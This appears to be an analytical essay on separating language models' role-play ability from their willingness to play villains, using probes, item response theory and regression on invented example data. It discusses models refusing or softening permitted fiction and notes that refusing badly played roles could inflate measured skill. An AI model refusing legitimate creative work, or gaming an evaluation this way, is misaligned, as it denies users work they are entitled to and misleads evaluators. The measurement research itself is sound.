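*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for personas in the weights. The researchers ran text that fits a persona through the model and scored each weight by its size times the average size of the input it multiplies. They kept the highest-scoring weights for each output and set the rest to zero. A contrastive version favoured weights whose inputs differed most between two opposite personas. The remaining *subnetwork* should behave like the persona without any instruction.

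Ye and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-13B on one trait, wealth-seeking. With all four pruning methods, the tuned model chose answers that fit the persona more often, by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. The highest rates were 66.0% for the base model and 70.5% for the tuned one. Ye and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning stabilises the form of the output and leaves the persona's pathways largely intact.

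The 5-point difference is small, and the experiments used a single random seed. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which would fit a test with 200 questions, so the difference may be only ten questions. The comparison also lacks a score for the tuned model under an ordinary prompt. The tuned model's advantage could therefore come from being better at answering this type of question rather than from storing the persona more separately.

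There is more evidence for the broader claim that base models already contain these personas, but it is similarly ambiguous. The base model chose the wealth-seeking answer 44% of the time with a prompt alone, and up to 66% of the time after pruning. But choosing which of billions of weights to delete is a kind of fitting, and the text used to choose them contains the persona's answers. Pruning may therefore create some of the persona's behaviour rather than reveal behaviour the model already had. Applying the method to an arbitrary "persona", such as one that prefers answers starting with a vowel, would help to show how much it creates.

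On a separate multiple-choice test with characters from five scripts, the published prompting scores for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B are identical to two decimal places on every script. This may be a copying error, so the apparent advantage over prompting on this test is hard to judge.

The study also helps interpret the similarity figures for the Assistant Axis. Its subnetworks for two Myers–Briggs personality types, INFJ and INFP, had cosine similarities of 0.97 at a middle layer and 0.99 near the output, and the attempt to switch the model between them failed. A similarity of 0.99 between the vectors for the same character in base and post-trained Gemma therefore means little until we know how similar the vectors for different characters are.

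### Saying something false in character

Playing a historical character can require a model to assert things it would otherwise call false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examines whether this changes only the text or also how the model's activations represent truth. The paper uses sets of statements built around figures such as Charles Darwin. Two of the sets contain statements considered false today, but Darwin would have accepted those in one set (such as "light travels through an aether") and rejected those in the other (such as "the Sun orbits the Earth"). If a role changes how the model represents truth, a probe should rate the statements the character would have accepted as truer than those he would have rejected.

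Sturgeon and colleagues trained the probe on plain true and false statements. They also had the model assert a claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree.", and recorded whether it defended the claim. They produced the personas with prompts, examples in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning, and a more intensive method called Open Character Training. For contrast, they trained other models on narrow sets of harmful advice, such as risky financial tips, a kind of training known to cause broader misbehaviour.

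Fine-tuning on a persona changed the model's statements much more than the probe's truth ratings. The model playing Darwin asserted that the aether carries light, but when challenged it said it was no physicist and withdrew the claim. By contrast, one of the models trained on harmful advice called Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities reasonable and repeated this when challenged, and the probe rated such claims as much truer than before the training. Open Character Training fell between the two. Its models defended their claims about as often as the harmful-advice models did, and its effect on the probe's ratings was clearer in Llama-3.3-70B than in the smaller Qwen-3-8B.

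Role-play did have some effect on the probe's readings. With every method, falsehoods the character would have accepted scored as less false than those he would have rejected. A separate probe for what the character would endorse had a direction nearly at right angles to the truth direction. The activations can therefore contain both a character's opinion and the model's own judgement of the facts.

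Both measures are imperfect. When the model playing Darwin backs down, it may still be acting well, since a modest naturalist might well defer to physicists. A low defence rate therefore doesn't prove that the model had stepped back from the role. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. The harmful-advice models were also tested on different statements, many of them moral verdicts like the one about Pol Pot, and a probe trained on plain facts may be less reliable on those. Still, the researchers found that these models defended such statements more than ordinary truths, so they hadn't simply become more likely to defend any claim.

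The contrast suggests a way to tell whether a checkpoint has become better at playing villains or its default character has become more villainous. The model might write the same monologue in either case. If it has become better at playing villains, the probe should still classify the villain's false claims as false, and the model should stop asserting them once the scene ends.

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing measures can't distinguish a model that holds a belief from one that role-plays holding it. It suggests testing harmful beliefs, because a model might refuse to role-play those. This helps only if we already know which beliefs the model would refuse to role-play.

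Willingness may also affect how deep a persona appears. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues) reports that a two-sentence system prompt produced personas at least as deep as those from fine-tuning in GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, two models that accept personas readily. A commenter doubted the result, citing work in which fine-tuned personas held up much better against adversarial prompts. If the result is right, a difference in depth between a compliant checkpoint and a reluctant one could be due to willingness.

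### From a separable persona to a performance

A distinct representation of a character inside a model does not show that the model can play that character well or would agree to. The model's activations can separate King Joffrey from Jean Valjean as long as it registers some difference between texts about them, but playing Joffrey requires it to choose words, keep track of the scene and sustain his cruelty over many turns. A model that refuses to play any villain would still have a vector for Joffrey if an experimenter gave it his dialogue to read.

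Steering can provide evidence about skill if raters grade the resulting performances. In this invented example, a post-trained model receives 100 villain prompts at three strengths of steering away from the Assistant.

| Steering | Attempts | Convincing portrayals | Convincing share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Moderate | 80 | 62 | 78% |
| Strong | 95 | 19 | 20% |

Moderate steering adds 20 attempts and 14 convincing portrayals, so the model probably had the skill to play some of the villains it had been declining. Strong steering makes the model attempt almost every villain but makes the writing much worse, so a researcher who tried only that setting would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't play the villains it had declined.

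Steering by the same amount in a random direction would show whether the gain depends on the Assistant Axis or whether any disturbance reduces refusals. Testing harmless characters at each steering strength would show when steering starts to damage the acting. If a base model gains nothing from the same steering, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the direction may not control which character it writes.

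## Statistical models that estimate ability and willingness separately

A researcher can separately estimate a checkpoint's ability and willingness from its pattern of successes, failures and refusals. Unlike steering and helpful-only training, this doesn't alter the model. Most of the methods come from educational testing, where students who skip questions cause a similar problem.

### Item response theory

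*Item response theory* treats a test result as the product of both the test taker and the question. In its common two-parameter form,

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the test taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and a test taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance.

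Suppose a scene with King Joffrey has difficulty 1 and training raises a checkpoint's ability from 0 to 2. With a = 1, the chance of a convincing portrayal rises from 27% to 73%. With a = 2, it rises from 12% to 88%, so a scene with a = 2 distinguishes the two checkpoints better.

Because the formula accounts for difficulty, it can compare checkpoints that played different scenes. But the estimates depend on the formula. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, points out that two models with the same accuracy can get different values of θ if they miss questions with different discrimination.

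The meaning of θ also depends on what counts as success. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the formula to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, several of which reward refusing harmful requests. On those benchmarks, a model with high "ability" refuses a lot. Estimates from two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with estimates from OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the shared dimension "refusal strictness" and found it almost unrelated to truthfulness.

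None of these benchmarks involves role-play, but the result suggests that part of a checkpoint's reluctance to play villains may come from general strictness. If refusals to play villains count as failures, a single θ mixes skill and willingness, just as an average score does.

Item response theory also needs many test takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that an ordinary fit was unstable even with 192 models. When they split the models into two halves, the 25 AdvBench questions that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the other. Adding priors that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Two checkpoints are far too few to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of 100 scenes, so those values would have to come from a larger set of models or from raters.

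### Traits that can be too weak or too strong

In the formula above, more ability never hurts performance, but more of a propensity can. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al.) gives the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A model too inclined to take risks picks the $500 gamble, while an overcautious one takes the certain $10.

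Their model therefore gives each question a band, from a lower limit b_l to an upper limit b_u, and multiplies two of the earlier curves:

P(success) = A × σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity. The first curve falls when θ drops below the band and the second when θ rises above it. With a′ = a and A = 1, the formula would give a model in the middle of the band less than a 100% chance of success, and the chance would be lower the narrower the band. That would be wrong for many questions. If a red pot holds $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to a mistake, but a model without that preference should always succeed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues fix this with

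a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1

A = 1/σ(a′r)²

where r is half the width of the band. The chance of success is then exactly 100% in the middle and close to 50% at each limit.

The limits for the gamble are −3 and 1, on a scale where positive numbers mean risk aversion, so half the width is 2. If a = 1, then a′ = e^0.5 ≈ 1.65 and A ≈ 1.08.

| Risk aversion θ | Chance of choosing the best gamble |
|---|---|
| −3 (lower limit) | 54% |
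| −1 (middle) | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 (upper limit) | 54% |
| 2 | 17% |

The ability formula is the limiting case in which there is no such thing as too much of the trait. As b_u goes to infinity, the second curve goes to 1. The correction terms also drop out, because a′ goes to a and A goes to 1, which leaves σ(a(θ − b_l)).

Both limits are needed because the middle of the band is 0 both when a question requires exact neutrality and when the trait is irrelevant to the question. The band has zero width in the first case and infinite width in the second.

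### What the measurements showed

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested models from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1), plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They measured four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. Each model answered without a system prompt and with seven prompts that ranged from an extreme push in one direction (−3) to an extreme push in the other (+3).

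The 1,412 questions are deliberately easy. A wrong answer to a hard question could come from either the propensity or a lack of ability, but models rarely lack the ability to answer an easy one, so an error is better evidence of the propensity. Each question has three options. Two suit opposite ends of the scale, and a strongly biased model should never choose the third, so a model that guesses gets a lower score.

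In this study, "steerability" means the correlation between the requested and measured levels of a propensity. It was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. A high correlation doesn't mean that the model reached the requested level. Llama 3.2 had a correlation of 0.95 for ultracrepidarianism, yet its measured level stayed below zero even when the requested level was +3. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say that the model may have been unable to follow the prompts or may have resisted them. Easy questions remove the difficulty of the task, but following the prompt also takes skill, so it remains unclear whether a model that falls short was unable or unwilling to follow it.

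They then tested whether propensities help to predict success on other tasks. Models prompted to be too cautious, neutral or too confident answered 360 questions about short passages, half of which couldn't be answered from the passage. A classifier predicted which questions each model would get right. It was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the classifier used annotations of each question's demands on 18 abilities, the average AUROC was 0.67 to 0.69, depending on the prompt. Adding an annotation for ultracrepidarianism raised it by 0.016 to 0.019.

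On six existing benchmarks not designed around a propensity, including the LSAT and SAT exams, the gain from including propensities was larger when the classifier had not trained on the benchmark it was predicting. The gain was 0.019 in that case, with improvements for ten of the 12 models. When the classifier had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, which could be chance.

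Combining propensities with abilities therefore gives a real but small gain. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on others. The results support this claim only indirectly, because the added annotations describe the questions and the classifier never receives a model's estimated θ. They do support the weaker claim that questions make demands on propensities as well as abilities.

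### A battery of 28 propensities

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 28 propensities, including altruism, need for power, the Big Five personality traits, and the Dark Triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice questions, each with an intended band on a scale from −3 to +3. GPT-5.1 then used the scoring guide to assign each question a band without seeing the intended one.

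The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. The second figure has a high baseline because the battery uses only six intended bands, in equal numbers. A rater that always answered "−2 to +2" would come within one level at both ends on four of the six bands, or 67% of the questions. A rater that always gave the same one of the six bands would match 17% exactly. GPT-5.1 beat both baselines, but it erred systematically, tending to lengthen the shortest bands and shorten the longest. Exact agreement was below 9% on the two bands that stop at 0.

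Agreement also varied by trait, with 62.1% for cooperativeness and 6.2% for psychopathy, one of the traits most relevant to playing villains. Romero and colleagues stress that the comparison checks only whether the rater recovers the intended band. There is no independent truth about which band is right. The battery paper also does not estimate any model's propensity.

### What a persona version would need

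Romero and colleagues separate propensities from personas because it would take hundreds of overlapping scales to measure every detail of a persona like a middle-aged grocer who bowls and likes spaghetti. A role-play test could be limited to the few traits that define each character.

The two-sided model suits this well, because a portrayal can fail by showing too much or too little of a trait. Readers might place Maeve, the scheming queen from Yi and colleagues' example, between 1 and 3 on deceit and between −1 and 1 on open aggression. Claude Opus 4.1's shouting version would fall below the deceit range and above the aggression range. This describes a sanitised portrayal more precisely than a low fidelity score does.

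People who know the stories should set the bands for at least a sample of scenes, because a language model recovered the bands for psychopathy so badly. The scenes should also be easy to write. An evaluator could offer the checkpoint a fitting, a softened and an overdone version of Maeve's next line and ask which she would say. Choosing a line takes less skill than writing one, so a checkpoint that writes bland villains but reliably picks the fitting line can at least recognize what the character calls for. A checkpoint that picks the softened line for Maeve and the fitting one for Jean Valjean may be reluctant, but it may also misunderstand schemers.

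Some bands must allow for refusals that are in character. For example, a loyal butler who should refuse to poison his master belongs near the bottom of an obedience scale.

These scales don't apply when the model itself refuses. If a checkpoint won't play Maeve at all, there is no portrayal to rate for deceit. Scoring the refusal as zero deceit would treat it as if the checkpoint had played her as honest, so the statistical model needs a separate equation for refusals.

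### Students who skip questions

Researchers who analyse school tests already use such an equation. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, describes a model with two hidden quantities for each student, an ability θ and a tendency to respond ξ:

P(attempt) = σ(ξ − β)

P(correct if attempted) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here β describes how much a question discourages students from attempting it, and b describes how hard it is. The same two equations can describe villain prompts. In the invented example from the first section, the post-trained model attempted 60% of the villains and was convincing in 80% of those attempts. If all the scenes were alike, that would mean ξ − β = 0.41 and, with a = 1, θ − b = 1.39. Under these equations, training could change ξ without changing θ.

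The model makes the strong assumption that, once we know a student's θ and ξ, whether they skip a question does not depend on whether they would have got it right. Robitzsch shows by simulation that scoring skipped questions as wrong gives biased results if this assumption holds, and that the model with two hidden quantities gives biased results if students skip only questions they would have got wrong.

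In the mathematics part of PISA 2018, an international school test, scoring skipped questions as wrong fitted the data better than the model with two hidden quantities for most countries. A more flexible model, which lets skipping depend on the answer the student would have given, also fitted better than that model. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) found that, within one test, responding depended clearly on ability for a group of mostly mathematical questions, but only weakly for questions on logic and verbal comprehension.

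We can't tell from these findings which assumption suits villain scenes. A student usually skips a question because it is hard, but a model may refuse a scene because it is vicious, and vicious scenes may be harder to write, easier, or neither. In the invented test, the willing copy was convincing in 27 of the 40 refused scenes (68%) and 54 of the other 60 (90%), so the refused scenes were harder in that case.

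Robitzsch also objects, regardless of fit, that if skipping isn't penalized, a country can improve its result by teaching students to skip hard questions. Similarly, a developer could raise a checkpoint's skill among attempts by training it to refuse every character it plays badly.

Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, observed a similar effect on factual questions. They made five models more or less ready to refuse by changing only the system prompt. In all five, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose with the number of refusals, although the models' knowledge was the same. They propose asking the refused questions again with a prompt that requires an answer, then calculating how closely refusals track errors. A second request may not work for villain roles, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused in Gusev's benchmark despite a similar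 instruction. Answers from a helpful-only copy could be used instead, if the copy is otherwise similar enough.

### How wrong could the skill estimate be?

Without a second pass or a willing copy, a researcher can still calculate the lowest and highest possible skill over the full set. In the invented example, the base model refused only three villains. Counting incoherent outputs as failed attempts, its skill is 37% if it would have failed all three of those scenes and 40% if it would have succeeded in all three. The same calculation puts the post-trained model's skill between 48% and 88%.

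| | Convincing attempts | Refused | Skill if all refused scenes fail | Skill if all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 37 | 3 | 37% | 40% |
| Post-trained model | 48 | 40 | 48% | 88% |

Even the combination least favourable to post-training, 48% against 40%, gives a gain of 8 points. The conclusion that skill rose therefore holds however the refused scenes would have gone, but the size of the gain depends on them and could be anywhere from 8 to 51 points.

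The range accounts only for uncertainty about the missing outcomes, not for sampling error. With 100 prompts per model, chance alone could plausibly produce a gap of 8 points, so a real study would need more prompts before relying on the worst case.

The result also depends on the rule for incoherent outputs. If a researcher counts the base model's 50 incoherent outputs as non-attempts, 53 outcomes are missing and its skill could be anywhere from 37% to 90%. That range contains the post-trained model's range, so we can no longer say which model is more skilled. Counting incoherent outputs as failed attempts makes more sense for measuring skill, because an incoherent scene is some evidence that the model can't write it.

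### Splitting the villain shortfall

Harmless characters show how much the post-trained model loses when it has to play villains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it also receives 100 benign prompts, attempts all of them and is convincing in 88. Its villain total of 48 is 40 points lower. Part of the shortfall comes from refusals and part from weaker portrayals:

- It refused 40 villains. If it would have played them as well as the benign characters, the refusals cost 40 × 0.88 = 35.2 points.
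- It attempted 60 villains and was convincing in 80% of them, 8 percentage points less than for benign characters. This cost 60 × 0.08 = 4.8 points.

On this reckoning, refusals account for 88% of the shortfall. The first calculation depends on the assumption about the refused scenes, and other assumptions give quite different results:

| How the 40 refused scenes would have gone | Points lost to refusal | Points lost to weaker portrayals |
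|---|---|---|
| All would have failed | 0 | 40 |
| As well as with the willing copy (27 convincing) | 27 | 13 |
| As well as the attempted villains (80%) | 32 | 8 |
| As well as the benign characters (88%) | 35.2 | 4.8 |
| All would have succeeded | 40 | 0 |

The first and last rows make extreme assumptions. Under the other three, refusals account for 27 to 35 of the 40 points, so they are the main cause in each. The willing copy in the second row might write slightly worse than the original, in which case refusals account for more than 27 points.

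### Where softened villains belong

So far, the split has counted the eight sanitised portrayals as failed attempts, which treats them as weak writing. If the model softened those villains because it was reluctant, they should count as refusals, and its estimated skill on the remaining attempts rises to 92%.

| Softened villains counted as reluctance | Points lost to refusal or softening | Points lost to weaker portrayals |
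|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 4.8 |
| Four of the eight | 38.7 | 1.3 |
| All eight | 42.2 | −2.2 |

Moving eight outputs is enough to eliminate the loss from weak writing. In the last row the loss is negative, meaning that the model appears to play villains better than benign characters. A data set with 30 softened villains could be consistent with almost any split between ability and willingness.

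A scheme with more categories helps only if the analysis keeps them. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts responses to sensitive requests into full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance and full compliance, but its main analysis merges these into two groups, separating partial refusal from partial compliance. Raters are likely to disagree about which of those two groups a softened villain belongs in.

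*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of unanswerable questions about images, gives each response one main label, such as an attempted answer or a refusal, and a separate mark if it contains both refusal language and a real attempt. A role-play rater could likewise record whether the model attempted the scene and, separately, whether it softened the character. The researcher can then calculate the split twice, counting softened portrayals on one side and then on the other, and report both results. Deliberately flawed performances would need a third mark, but raters often can't recognise them.

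### A two-part regression

To compare checkpoints, a researcher needs both kinds of character from each of them. Suppose the base model attempted 98 of the same 100 benign prompts and was convincing in 49, or 50% of its attempts. The invented results are now complete:

| | Benign: attempts | Benign: convincing among attempts | Villains: attempts | Villains: convincing among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
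| Base model | 98% | 50% | 97% | 38% |
| Post-trained model | 100% | 88% | 60% | 80% |

A *two-part regression* fits one equation to whether the model attempts the role, using every prompt, and another to whether the portrayal is convincing, using only the attempts. Let C be 1 for the post-trained model and 0 for the base model, and let V be 1 for a villain and 0 for a benign character. Then

attempt rate = α0 + α1C + α2V + α3CV

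convincing rate among attempts = β0 + β1C + β2V + β3CV

The last term in each equation is the *interaction*, which applies only when the post-trained model plays a villain. With these four groups, subtraction gives the coefficients.

| Coefficient | Attempts | Quality | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| α0, β0 | 98% | 50% | The base model's result on benign characters |
| α1, β1 | +2 points | +38 points | The change with post-training on benign characters |
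| α2, β2 | −1 point | −12 points | The difference between villains and benign characters in the base model |
| α3, β3 | −39 points | +4 points | The change in that difference with post-training |

The best single estimate of a change in willingness specific to villains is α3, which is −39 because attempts at villains fell by 37 points while attempts at benign characters rose by 2. The estimate β1 is the gain in general role-play skill, and β2 is how much harder villains already were to play before post-training. A β3 of +4 means the quality gap between benign characters and villains shrank from 12 points to 8.

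The interaction for attempts, α3, is also less sensitive than the raw attempt rates to how incoherent outputs are treated. Suppose 45 of the base model's benign outputs and 50 of its villain outputs were incoherent. Counting these as non-attempts lowers the base model's attempt rate to 53% for benign characters and 47% for villains. Attempts at villains now appear to rise with post-training, from 47% to 60%, as in the first section. But α3 changes only from −39 to −34, because incoherence is about equally common with both kinds of character and the subtraction removes most of its effect. The main change is in α1, which rises from +2 to +47.

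For yes-or-no outcomes, many researchers would use logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds instead of percentage points. This keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, but when a checkpoint attempts every benign prompt, as here, the estimated coefficient grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the same problem for questions that divide their models perfectly, and prior assumptions help here too.

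The choice of scale can also change the sign of an interaction. The villain gap in quality shrinks from 12 to 8 percentage points, but grows from 0.48 to 0.61 in log-odds, because the 8-point drop, from 88% to 80%, is near the top of the scale, where each point is a larger change in log-odds. Both results are correct, so a claim that post-training made villains relatively harder or easier should hold on both scales or be reported with the scale used.

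The quality equation still covers only attempts, so β3 has the selection problem described above. If each refused scene in every group could have been either convincing or unconvincing, β3 could be anywhere from −31 to +14 points. Giving each prompt its own difficulty term helps because the equation then compares the checkpoints on scenes that both attempted. Collecting several replies per prompt also helps, because a scene that a checkpoint refuses four times out of five still provides one attempt to grade. For scenes that it always refuses, only outside evidence can narrow the range. If the willing copy's 27 convincing portrayals are a fair guide to the 40 refused scenes, β3 lies between −4 and +1 points.
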